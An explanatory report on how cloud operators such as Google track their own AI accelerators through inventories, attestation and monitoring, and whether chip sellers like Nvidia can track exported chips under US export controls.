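# Tracking where AI chips are: what cloud operators do with their own hardware, and whether it can be done for hardware they have sold

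## What does it mean to track an AI chip, and why does anyone want to?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training or running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Tracking a chip means keeping an up-to-date record of which unit it is, where it is, what condition it is in, and sometimes who is using it.

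Data-centre companies want to know where their machines are and what firmware they run, because a server that goes missing or runs unapproved firmware is both a loss and a way in for attackers. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google tracks its own AI chips, partly for security. The US government is worried about smuggling. It requires a licence to ship the most advanced chips to China and a number of other countries, and smugglers evade the requirement. Some members of Congress cited Google's practice to argue that sellers could track exported chips too, and the proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to detect when such chips are diverted. The strength of that argument depends on who holds the chip, which changes many times.

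### From designer to tenant

Nvidia designs its AI accelerators, and a foundry manufactures them, typically TSMC in Taiwan. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 percent as of 2023. A packaging firm joins each bare chip to its memory and tests it. A server maker then mounts the chip, often with seven others, in a machine that also holds ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. A distributor may buy the server and resell it. The server ends up with a data-centre operator, which may be a hyperscaler (a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that owns and runs very large data centres) or a neocloud, a smaller firm that specialises in renting out AI chips. Tenants rent computing time over the internet and never see the hardware.

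The company that runs a data centre does not necessarily own the hardware inside it. Suppose a leasing company in Singapore owns the servers, an operator in Malaysia houses and runs them, and a software firm headquartered in China rents the computing time. Quite possibly none of the three bought anything directly from Nvidia. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes customers like the software firm as using the computing power of chips in somebody else's building without receiving any hardware, software or technology.

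Each time a chip changes hands, the two parties involved have a record of it, but others may not, so the designer knows less about the chip with each handover. Google doesn't have this problem with the TPUs in its own data centres, because it designed and owns them, its staff have physical access to them, and it knows who rents them because it bills those customers.

### Why export rules make location matter

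The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts goods into numbered classes. Classes 3A090 and 4A090 generally cover advanced AI chips and servers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Whether these items need an export licence depends largely on where they are going. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence for about 40 countries. They also needed one for a buyer anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies with US headquarters,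 subject to reporting duties. BIS chose those five countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there, meaning the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. Exports that need a licence can still be approved. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review.

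After delivering a chip, the seller usually doesn't know where it is. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares what chip exporters and cloud companies can control. An exporter chooses the first destination and can vet the first buyer, but it has no direct control over resale, can't see what the chips are doing, and can't change the terms later. The paper notes that mechanisms inside the chip might one day change this. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that BIS, the US export control regulator, also has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. Smugglers take advantage of this by buying chips through shell companies in countries outside the controls and then moving them on. The same article includes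 an estimate that 100,000 chips reached China this way in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to one million, which is so wide mostly because little of this trade can be observed.

### Four questions under one word

"Tracking" an AI chip can mean establishing which chip it is (identity), where it is (location), whether it is working and unaltered (status), or who is using it (use). People who argue about tracking often switch between these meanings, and evidence that settles one question may not settle the others.

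The everyday tools are barcodes on parts, telemetry, attestation and customer checks. Telemetry is the readings that a machine sends about itself, such as temperature, power use, errors and workload. Attestation is a statement that a chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip it is and what firmware it runs. In a customer check, known in the trade as "know your customer" (KYC), a seller or cloud company finds out who a client is and who owns it.

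| Tool | Identity | Location | Status | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode | Yes, if the label is on the right unit | Only where somebody last scanned it | No | No |
| Telemetry | A serial number, on the software's word | Hints, such as a network address | Working: yes. Unaltered: not by itself | How busy the chip is, not for whom |
| Attestation | Yes, with a signature | No | Firmware unaltered: yes. Temperature or wear: no | No |
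| Customer check | No | Only the address the client gives | No | Yes, as far as the client's papers are true |

Strictly, a barcode identifies a label rather than the machine it is attached to. Someone has to stand next to the machine to scan it, so the record depends on that person's honesty and is only as current as the last visit. That may be enough inside a company's own building, but it is of little use for a server that has changed hands twice on another continent.

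Telemetry is more current, since it can arrive every few seconds, but it usually comes from software on the machine, and whoever administers the machine can switch that software off or feed it false readings. A network address is also weak evidence of location. It shows where traffic appears to enter the internet, and CSIS lists VPNs and proxies, which relay traffic through another place, among the ways to fake it.

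Customer checks work better for a cloud company than for a hardware seller. A cloud company can repeat them for as long as the customer rents from it. It can also see from its billing records how much computing each customer uses, which Heim and Egan take as a sign of how large an AI project is. A hardware seller can check its buyer before delivery, but a well-made shell company will have its paperwork in order.

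The difference between where a chip is and how it is used causes the most confusion. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor from the same coordinates. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that companies from China and other restricted countries have been able to rent controlled chips in data centres elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia. The November 2026 rule addresses that practice by requiring a licence when the supplier knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing to such companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation because the operator takes on a different tenant. Even a perfect location system would not detect that change, because the chips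 would not have moved.

### How attestation works

Remote location checks rely on attestation, the least familiar of the tools. Nvidia built it for confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware shields a tenant's data even from the data centre's own administrators. Attestation gives the tenant proof that it is dealing with a genuine GPU before it sends anything secret.

The proof starts from a root of trust, the small, protected hardware component that holds a device's key and that its other security checks depend on. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* notes that this component can sit inside the device or beside it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a security analysis with experiments on Nvidia's H100, describes both arrangements when a GPU starts up. On boards that have one, a separate controller from the company Microchip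 checks the GPU's first piece of firmware, and permanent code inside the GPU checks it again. That firmware runs only after passing these checks, and it then checks the signature on the next piece. An attacker who swaps in altered firmware should therefore fail before the GPU does any work.

The same analysis describes how the GPU gets its keys. Nvidia fuses a unique secret, the Device Identity Key, into each unit. This private key produces signatures that anyone with the matching public key can check without learning the secret. Nvidia certifies the public key, and further certificates link that certificate to a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key pair for signing reports and certifies it with the identity key. The second pair is derived from both the fused secret and measurements of the GPU's firmware, so different firmware gives a different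 reporting key.

A verifier who wants proof starts by checking the certificates. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. It also sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once, which the GPU includes in its report before signing it. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI systems, describes this step for Nvidia's Hopper generation. Without the nonce, someone could record one valid report and replay it for years.

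Besides the nonce, the report holds 64 records, each with a hash of something the GPU has measured, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. (A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes.) The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It then reads the driver and firmware versions, fetches Nvidia's reference values for those versions, and compares them with the report. If any value doesn't match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. The verifier can do the comparison locally or use Nvidia's cloud service, which returns a signed result, according to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*.

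Attestation proves a GPU's identity and firmware, but not its location. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* documentation lists what an attestation result contains: the hardware model, a unique device identifier, driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, whether the nonce matched, and a couple of dozen other items, none of which is a location. A verifier couldn't work out the location from these items either, because the challenge and the reply are short messages that can cross any network. A GPU in Shenzhen would return just as valid a report as one in Singapore. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes the same point about Nvidia's system, and adds that the system's guarantees require trust in the vendor's own keys.

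A missing report is even harder to interpret. A chip without power or a network connection can't send one, and CSIS points out that hyperscalers rarely run every chip they have bought and that some data centres stay off the internet on purpose. A tenant in confidential computing can refuse to send its data to a GPU that doesn't respond. A seller has no such leverage over a chip that has already left, and can't tell from the missing report whether the chip has been smuggled or is being stored as a spare.

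Checking a chip's location from afar still requires confirming its identity, because a distance measurement is of very little use if a different chip could respond in its place. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the die, the piece of silicon itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. A smuggler would need highly specialised tools to leave the key in Singapore and send the rest of the chip elsewhere, but the chips are so valuable that someone may think it worth trying.

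## How do large cloud companies keep track of their own AI chips?

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reports that Google tracks the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security purposes. The article relies on two unnamed sources with direct knowledge of Google's operations. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

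If the sources are right, Google has a record of where its accelerators are and uses it for security. The article doesn't describe how Google tracks the chips, how precise the locations are, or how often Google updates them. The chips may take part in the tracking themselves, or Google may look them up in a database. The "others" could be the Nvidia GPUs that Google buys, or all the processors in its buildings.

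It is easy to read too much into the claim because of its context. It follows a statement that the technology to verify chip locations exists but is not widely used. The article later explains a method that a law might rely on, in which a chip exchanges messages with a secure server and the travel time limits how far away the chip can be. Reuters did not report that Google uses this method. The claim is also consistent with Nvidia's public statement that it cannot track its products after selling them, because Google's practice concerns chips inside its own data centres.

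Google has published enough about how it manages its hardware to piece together most of the practice. But its security documents mostly describe servers in general, so for several steps we are inferring that AI chips are treated the same way.

### Arrival and inventory

Google tracks the location and status of equipment in its data centres with barcodes and asset tags, according to its *Google Security Overview* (2024). An older Google whitepaper says this tracking covers "all equipment" from acquisition through installation and retirement to destruction. *Data deletion on Google Cloud* (2024) adds that the tags feed an asset database, though that passage is about storage equipment. None of these passages mentions AI chips, but a rack of TPUs is equipment in the ordinary sense of the word.

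Barcode records stay accurate only if nobody moves a machine unnoticed. Google uses metal detectors and video surveillance to stop people from taking equipment off the data-centre floor without authorisation. Staff must pass badge and biometric checks in a corridor to reach the floor, and only approved employees in specific roles may enter.

Google also keeps some servers in buildings that belong to other companies. According to its *infrastructure security design overview* (2024), Google runs its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors there, independent of the building operator's. Controlling the entrances and exits therefore matters more for keeping the inventory accurate than owning the building.

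*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of an AI chip inventory. In it, Google engineers describe the software that runs the company's TPUv4 supercomputers. Each TPU machine has a tray with four chips. Sixteen machines fill a rack and form a "cube" of 64 chips, and 64 cubes make a supercomputer of 4,096 chips. A dedicated database models this hardware as a graph, with entries for racks, switches and cubes, including the trays and chips inside each cube and the cables that connect it to the rest. The scheduling software uses this database as its source of truth.

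The software needs this much detail because of how the chips communicate. Each TPU has direct links to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and a user who wants to train a model requests a grid of a certain shape. Google's scheduler, Borg, picks a set of cubes, and another program turns tiny mirrors inside optical switches so that light from one cube reaches the next. Before the job begins, a health check runs on every machine and the software validates the links. If the database listed a rack in the wrong place, the software would presumably connect the wrong cubes and the job would fail to start. Starting jobs therefore tests the inventory far more often than a yearly stocktake would.

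Google's engineers have documented that the company records the position of its TPUs down to the tray. Zu and colleagues say this is done to keep training jobs running and to repair faults. Reuters' sources spoke of security. The same record could serve both purposes, but Zu and colleagues don't make that connection.

### An identity the machine can prove

A barcode can end up on the wrong machine, so Google also gives each server an identity that the server can prove cryptographically. The identity depends on Titan, a small security chip that Google designs and builds into its servers as a root of trust. *How Google enforces boot integrity on production machines* (2024) describes the process. Google gives each Titan chip a unique secret during manufacture and endorses the key that the chip derives from it, much as Nvidia does with its GPUs.

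Each server also has a machine credential, made up of a pair of keys and a certificate signed by Google's internal certificate authority. Before two machines on the production network exchange traffic, each checks the other's certificate. If somebody plugged in an unauthorised server, the other machines would not communicate with it because it would have no credential. Google can revoke a machine's identity centrally after a security incident, and it routinely replaces certificates and keys.

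Google protects the credential by sealing it, which means encrypting it so that the server can only decrypt it after starting up with the right software. Google describes these steps:

1. When Google updates a server's software, its automation sends the list of intended versions to the service that issues credentials.
2. That service asks the server's Titan chip for an encryption key that will work only if the server has booted those versions.
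3. The service checks that the conditions attached to the key match the list, issues the credential and encrypts it with the key.
4. The server stores the encrypted credential on its disk until the next start.

The next time the server starts, it goes through a measured boot. Titan measures the boot firmware, the boot firmware measures the operating system, and the operating system measures the programs that run on it. If every measurement matches the conditions, the server can decrypt its credential and join the network. If not, it gets no work until the automated repair systems have dealt with it.

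Titan derives its keys in a way that protects against an attacker reinstalling an old version of Titan's own firmware that has a known flaw. Firmware version X can obtain keys for version X and older versions, but not for newer ones. After fixing a flaw, Google issues new credentials tied to the new version, which a chip running the old firmware cannot decrypt.

Checking a single identity for the whole server doesn't verify its parts. Modern servers contain several processors with their own firmware, and many have several roots of trust. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes a signed policy for each server that lists the unique hardware identity, firmware version and expected measurements of every root of trust the server should contain. Google generates the policy from a model of the hardware, which it updates when someone assembles or repairs the machine. Just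 before assigning work, the scheduler requests an attestation from each root of trust and compares it with the policy. So if a technician replaced a part that has its own root of trust and Google didn't update its hardware model, the check should fail, even if the new part was genuine and of the same type.

The policy links each root of trust to its "physical location", which here means its position inside the machine, not the building or country. The repair systems need to know this position. *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes the wider family of security hardware that Titan belongs to. It reports that Google was adding regional information to more of its internal identity systems, so that an intruder with access in one place would need further credentials to move to another. This puts a region into a credential but does not measure where the hardware is.

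### Monitoring and alarms

Google continuously collects readings from machines in use. *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* (2024) defines this space as the zone between arm's length from a machine and the software running on it. Someone with a legitimate reason to stand that close could still plug something in or open the case. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer separate from the main processor, which can report login attempts, newly inserted devices and alarms from tamper sensors. With a hardware root of trust, the controller can also prove that it started up safely, which gives Google more reason to believe its reports.

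On TPU machines, a program called healthd monitors the hardware and its links, according to Zu and colleagues. When it finds a fault, the scheduler warns the affected jobs so they can save their progress if possible, and the faulty hardware goes to repair. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) covers later generations and describes how, with Ironwood, Google extended these checks from software into the hardware itself. An Ironwood supercomputer has 2,304 host computers with four TPUs each, or 9,216 chips in total.

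These readings cover health and tampering, but combined with the inventory they also help Google track where its machines are. If a TPU machine stops reporting, Google can look up its rack and send somebody to check whether it has lost power or is no longer there.

Google says an immediate response is needed if, for example, the alarm on a secure rack door goes off and a sensor shows that somebody has opened the case of a machine inside. Programs on the exposed machines can then shut down sensitive services and wipe sensitive data. The network can cut off the whole rack, and the scheduler can restart the work on other machines or in another data centre. Google's own assessment is that an attacker who reaches a machine this way still can't extract data from it or move on to other systems.

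When a machine fails attestation, the response is milder. Google stops giving it customer jobs, and the repair system automatically tries to reinstall its software. Google reports that most failures come from bugs in software updates, though malice is possible. If failures rise during an update, the system halts the update and alerts engineers. A failed check of this kind is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing on its own, even on Google's own machines.

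Google documents parts of what would happen if an insider took a TPU server out of the building, though not the case as a whole. Google can revoke the server's credential so that it can't rejoin the production network. The thief would have trouble reading any drives because, as Google explains in its account of Titanium, the keys that protect stored data are never kept permanently on the machines that hold the drives. The missing machine should also show up as a mismatch between the inventory and the monitoring. But going by what Google describes, the thief would still have working chips, because revoking a credential doesn't disable a processor.

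### Repair, retirement and destruction

Most hardware leaves its rack because it is broken or obsolete. *How Google protects its production services* (2026) says that Google's controls are meant to ensure that technicians reach a machine only when they have a valid business reason. It also describes how Google limits access to the software that runs its data centres, including the services that provision machines and manage them over their lifetime. Staff generally need a justification and a colleague's approval for sensitive actions, except in emergencies when everybody is locked out. The asset database probably has the same protection, which would make it difficult for a lone employee to remove a machine from both the building and the records.

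According to Google's infrastructure overview, the company removes a component from inventory and retires it if it fails a performance test. The rules it describes for storage are much stricter. Before a retired encrypted drive leaves Google's custody, the company cleans it in several steps with two independent verifications, and shreds it on site if the cleaning fails. Infosec Institute's *Cloud data sanitization best practices for secure storage* reports that since November 2025 Google has relied entirely on cryptographic erasure, which deletes the encryption keys and leaves the data unreadable. Google notes that the US standards agency NIST accepts this method in its guidelines on wiping storage.

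Google documents in some detail a chain of custody for storage devices, which is an unbroken record of who has held each device from purchase to destruction. AI chips are covered only by the general rule about failed components and the older whitepaper's promise about all equipment. The difference makes sense if the main worry is customer data, because a drive keeps its contents without power and an accelerator's memory soon loses them. An export-control official would worry more about accelerators, because a retired one that still works may be worth a lot to a smuggler, who would have little interest in a wiped drive.

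### What the tracking is for

Google's security documents are mainly about protecting data. The Titanium document lists the attacks Google expects on its servers. A rogue employee might steal a drive, or freeze a memory module so that it keeps its contents long enough to be read elsewhere. They might also plug in a malicious device, attach a debugging tool to the motherboard or tap a network cable. Someone could compromise the manufacturer or intercept the delivery, so that the machine arrives with altered firmware. Attackers can also work remotely. For example, a customer who rents an entire server might try to leave something behind for the next tenant, so Google restarts the server between such customers and checks its measurements again.

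This list includes insiders stealing drives and memory for the data on them, but not stealing accelerators to sell. The same document says that Google relies on physical security partly to protect its capital investments, which would include the accelerators. So guards, cameras and metal detectors are the main protection against theft of the chips themselves, and the inventory shows what has gone missing.

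A company would need nearly all of this record even if nobody stole chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work at the same time, and one failure interrupts the whole job. Suppose a job needs 1,024 machines and each is available 99.9 percent of the time. If faults are independent, all 1,024 are available together only about 36 percent of the time. Google replaces faulty cubes with healthy ones and routes traffic around broken links, and Zu and colleagues report that this gives the TPUv4 supercomputers 99.98 percent availability. To do this, the software needs a record of which units are healthy and where they are.

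Smaller operators have similar systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of several clusters with thousands of GPUs. Software on every machine runs health checks in the background, and a machine that fails one gets no new jobs. Repairs range from a reboot to handing the machine over to the vendor, and a two-strike rule for each check identifies machines that keep failing. A repaired machine has to pass a stress test of 2 to 2.5 hours before it returns to work. To count strikes, the system has to recognise individual machines over time.

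A company that spends billions on servers also has to know which ones it still owns, for its balance sheet and its insurers. None of these documents discusses this reason, but it is a fairly safe inference from ordinary business practice.

### Which controls cover AI chips?

Google's documents cover different hardware, so a passage cited as a precedent for tracking AI chips may be about hard drives. The clearest link between Google's security controls and AI chips is in its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), which describes a service for processing personal data with Google's AI models. Google extended its Titanium security architecture to TPU hardware, starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. In this service, TPU servers must pass attestation before they receive the credentials they need to communicate. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) included the hardened TPU platform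 in an outside review of the service that took 100 person-days. These controls are meant to keep users' data private, including from Google's own staff, and not to track where the chips are.

Other accelerators can use Caliptra, an open-source root of trust inside the processor package that gives it a unique identity. Google says Caliptra is meant for chips such as CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, but doesn't specify which models in its fleet have it. In *Proactive prevention*, Ketkar and abhijithmp of Google Cloud describe checks for hardware and software faults, and say this work covers the entire lifecycle of every GPU that enters the fleet.

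| What Google does | Hardware that its documents name | Evidence that it covers AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks location with barcodes and asset tags | Equipment in general; storage devices | Inferred |
| Models racks, trays and chips in a database | TPUs (fourth generation) | Documented, for scheduling and repair |
| Ties a machine's credential to a Titan chip | Servers with Titan | Documented for TPU servers in Private AI Compute; inferred for others |
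| Gives the processor its own identity (Caliptra) | CPUs, GPUs and TPUs | Documented as a design; number of chips unknown |
| Monitors health and faults | TPU machines | Documented |
| Isolates a rack after a tamper alarm | Machines and racks | Inferred |
| Verifies erasure and destroys what it can't erase | Storage devices | Not documented |
| Tracks location for security | In-house AI chips "and others" | Reported by Reuters from two unnamed sources |

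The simplest explanation of the Reuters report is that Google combines these records. The inventory lists each machine's rack, the cryptographic identity confirms that the right machine is in it, and the monitoring shows that the machine is still connected. Google could then look up any TPU's building, row and tray without the chip measuring its own position. Google may also have an unpublished system, based on timing or something else, but the documented controls are enough to explain what the two sources told Reuters, so their account is weak evidence that any such system exists.

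### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Reuters' sources spoke only about Google, but Amazon and Microsoft have comparable security hardware. Amazon builds its cloud servers around its own Nitro system, which includes a security chip that protects the server's firmware. Microsoft started the Caliptra project with Google, AMD and Nvidia, so Microsoft can also use the design that can give Google's processors an identity. As with Titan, no one can tell where a machine is from these components without an inventory.

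Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, tracks each piece of storage media from acquisition to destruction in an asset management system, according to Infosec Institute. This account is second-hand and, again, about storage. Microsoft probably also keeps records of its accelerators, since they are far more expensive than drives, but this is an inference.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, which requires an organisation to keep an inventory of its information and associated assets, including who is responsible for them. An auditor can ask to see the inventory and check whether staff keep it up to date. Each company can choose how it meets this requirement, so a certificate is evidence that an inventory exists, but not that the chips report their own location.

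Unlike the other three, Meta runs its AI chips mainly for its own products and research. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) examines how often jobs fail, and why, on two large Meta clusters. Meta also has a monitoring tool called GCM, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists among existing systems for taking faulty machines out of service and repairing them. The paper and the tool are evidence that Meta closely monitors the condition of its machines, but neither deals with theft or with proving where a chip is.

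## What changes once the chip belongs to someone else?

One could infer from Google's tracking of its own AI chips that Nvidia could track the ones it sells. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters that the technology for tracking sold chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts agreed. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, also said that the technology exists.

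Foster's claim is about the chip, but Google's tracking, as far as its documents describe it, depends mostly on things outside the chip: guarded doors, a network that rejects unknown machines, and a database that must be accurate for jobs to start. Nvidia's customers get the chip without any of these, so the inference holds only if a seller can keep or replace them.

### What a seller keeps

Inside its own buildings, an operator controls the site, the network, the software on each server and the inventory. Its staff can inspect any rack in person, and it has no reason to deceive itself about where its chips are. After a sale, the seller can try to keep some of this control through contract terms or features built into the chip.

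| What the operator has | What a seller can keep by contract | What a seller can keep by technology |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the site | A ban on moving the machines without consent | Nothing |
| Control of the network | A promise to let the chip contact an outside server | Signed messages, which the owner can block or delay but not forge |
| Control of the server's software | A promise to run a monitoring program | Signed firmware on the chip, but nothing on the rest of the server |
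| An up-to-date inventory | A duty to report moves and resales | A key that proves which unit is replying |
| Staff who can walk to the rack | Visits, when the owner opens the door | Nothing |
| No wish to deceive itself | Penalties, and the threat of no further sales | Nothing, though signatures make some lies harder |

The buyer takes complete control of the site. No feature of a chip can stop its owner from unplugging it and moving it. A seller can negotiate a right to visit, and an inspector who reads serial numbers gets very good evidence, but only of where the machines were that day. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says that in-person inspections of exported chips are possible but don't really happen.

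Google can cut a server off from its production network by revoking the server's certificate. Nvidia can revoke a GPU's certificate too, but this has no effect unless the machines around the GPU check the certificate, and the owner of those machines decides whether they do.

The owner also decides which outside servers the chip can reach. In the same article, Scott Best of Rambus, a company that designs security hardware for chips, explains how an owner could abuse this. Suppose a chip estimates its location by timing messages to several Google servers. Inside a private data centre, the owner can set up impostor servers at the same network addresses, so the chip measures a delay of a few milliseconds even when the real server is on another continent. Best proposes authenticating the messages cryptographically, which stops the owner from forging replies but not from blocking them.

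The buyer's administrators can switch off a monitoring program they have promised to leave alone, but the GPU still accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. This control over firmware and the secret key in each unit are the most useful things Nvidia keeps after a sale.

Some chipmakers deliberately give up more control. Erik Wood of the German chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that his company puts a key into each chip at the factory to protect it as it moves through the supply chain. The customer then obtains a certificate online and takes over the root of trust, which lets the customer load its own keys and security policies. Buyers want this because they worry that someone may have tampered with the chip before it reached them. A design that left the seller in control would serve a different purpose, and customers would probably notice.

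Google's inventory stays accurate because the company uses it every time it starts a job on its TPUs. A seller has a list of serial numbers, each with a first buyer and a delivery address, and nothing corrects the list when that buyer resells the servers. A contract can require notice of a resale, but it generally binds only the companies that signed it. If the first buyer doesn't include the same requirement in its own resale contract, the seller may have a claim against that buyer but none against whoever now holds the chips.

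### Rights of access after the sale

The clearest example of a seller claiming such rights is Nvidia, which announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that can report the identity and location of data-centre chips. Nvidia will also inspect sites in person after shipments arrive. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce these terms or what happens to a customer that breaks them.

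Even without a stated penalty, Nvidia has leverage over a customer that wants to buy again. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes a global shortage of high-end GPUs. In a shortage, a growing neocloud has a strong reason to stay on good terms with its main supplier. Nvidia has no such leverage over a company that plans to buy once and disappear.

When a partner stands between Nvidia and the final customer, Nvidia also depends on the partner to put the terms into its own contracts. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) names International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia, as one of the Nvidia partners that the changes affect.

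### Tracking that works against the owner

Google tracks its hardware to protect itself against outsiders and individual employees, and it can use all its other employees to catch them. A technician who steals a TPU tray has to get past guards who don't work for him, and everyone else at the company wants the theft discovered.

Tracking sold hardware may have to work against the owner, who employs the guards, administers the network and keeps the records. Unlike a cloud operator tracking its own chips, whoever tracks sold chips has to consider that the owner may have a reason to falsify those records, as a tax auditor does with a company's books.

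Once a chip has been sold, a barcode database is of little use if the company that keeps it has something to hide. A signed attestation is still useful, but it doesn't show where the chip is, and the export rules depend on location. Mike Borza of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, is sceptical that adding location hardware would solve the problem. He told Semiconductor Engineering that people who want to keep using a device can easily defeat systems that locate it from nearby radio signals.

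A failed check is also harder to interpret once the chip has been sold. Google can treat a failed attestation on its own hardware as a probable software bug, without having to decide whether to accuse anyone. If a seller treated every failed or missing report as a sign of smuggling, it would accuse many honest customers, but if it ignored them, smugglers could blame theirs on bugs too.

A seller needs much less precise location data than Google does. Google's scheduler needs the exact rack and tray, while an export official would learn a lot from the country alone. Tim Fist, also of the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that tracking would give a rough, country-level location, and that even this was far more than BIS had. Nvidia could therefore lose most of Google's advantages and still answer the question that matters for export controls. But the case for tracking then has to rest on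 what the chip itself can prove over a network that somebody else controls, and Google's practice is little evidence for that either way.

### Four kinds of owner

How much of its ability to track chips a seller loses depends on who buys them. If a US hyperscaler buys Nvidia GPUs for a data centre it runs in Malaysia, almost all of the practices cloud operators use to track their own hardware still apply, because the new owner is a company like Google. It has its own guards, asset database and monitoring, and local staff can walk to the rack. This can be true even if it rents the building, since Google runs its own entry checks inside other companies' premises.

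The hyperscaler knows where each GPU is, but Nvidia and BIS know only what it tells them. A company headquartered in the United States has a lot to lose by sending its government a false inventory, so a written report may be good enough, and measuring the chips' distance from a server would add little. The bigger worry is who rents the chips. The hyperscaler is better placed to deal with this than any seller of hardware because, as Heim and Egan point out, a cloud company provides computing power from moment to moment and can cut a customer off at any time.

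A foreign neocloud that wants to comply can do most of this as well. It needs to monitor its GPUs for faults anyway, and it has as much reason as Google to notice a stolen server. It may not have custom security hardware like Google's Titan chip. It may also rent its building and servers, in which case part of its inventory depends on records that a landlord or leasing company keeps.

An honest neocloud's main difficulty is proving that it is honest. A dishonest one can fill in the same forms, and Nvidia can't tell from the paperwork which is which, so an honest one benefits from a check that doesn't rely on its word. Burga argues that with such checks the United States could allow more chips to go to countries it only partly trusts. An honest neocloud would agree by contract to install the monitoring program, leave it alone and let inspectors in. The program would then need to catch people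 stealing from the neocloud, just as Google's system is meant to catch people stealing from Google.

Almost none of a cloud operator's methods work on a shell company that plans to resell. It will sign any contract, and if it has no assets, the penalties won't deter it. It could receive the servers at the approved address, let the inspector in, run the monitoring program for a month and then ship everything to China. The final user has signed no contract, and Best says that users of diverted systems don't care much about a chip's history and are happy to run it in a private data centre. The secret key travels with the chip, so the chip could still prove its identity to Nvidia, but its new owner has no reason to connect it.

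The US government can still punish the people involved. Heim and Egan mention sanctions as one option once somebody has detected a violation, but that detection is missing here. The chips do stop reporting, which may help. Fist told Reuters that BIS has no idea which exported chips it should investigate first, and that location checks would separate those that are very likely still in place from those that need a closer look. The shell company's chips would be in the second group. This works better when more honest owners report regularly, because each one shortens the list of chips to investigate.

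Unfortunately, a bank or a defence ministry that keeps its machines off the internet would end up on the same list. Such an owner can copy nearly everything that Google does internally. It can guard the doors, scan barcodes and keep an asset database. It can also check attestations inside its closed network, because a verifier can compare a GPU's report with reference values locally. The owner may therefore know which rack every chip is in, but Nvidia receives none of this information and has only a delivery address.

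To confirm where sold chips are, somebody would have to visit, or the owner would have to send records that the seller can verify. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida, who co-founded the security company Caspia Technologies, described to Semiconductor Engineering a technique that might help. Neighbouring systems keep contacting each other, so they can detect when one is moved away from the group. The technique shows that the machines are together but not where they are, so it would not detect a smuggler moving the whole group. An inspector could combine it with occasional visits if the owner allowed them, but a defence ministry would probably object.

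### Google's TPUs in other companies' data centres

Google has recently become a seller too, so it now has to decide what to do about chips that leave its buildings. When Reuters reported on Google's chip tracking in May 2025, customers generally used TPUs through Google's cloud. Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in July 2026 that the company had delivered TPUs to customers' data centres for the first time in the second quarter. Ghoshal reports that she didn't name the customers or describe the commercial arrangements. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), by Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, lists deployment in customers' own data centres as the most recent use of the chips.

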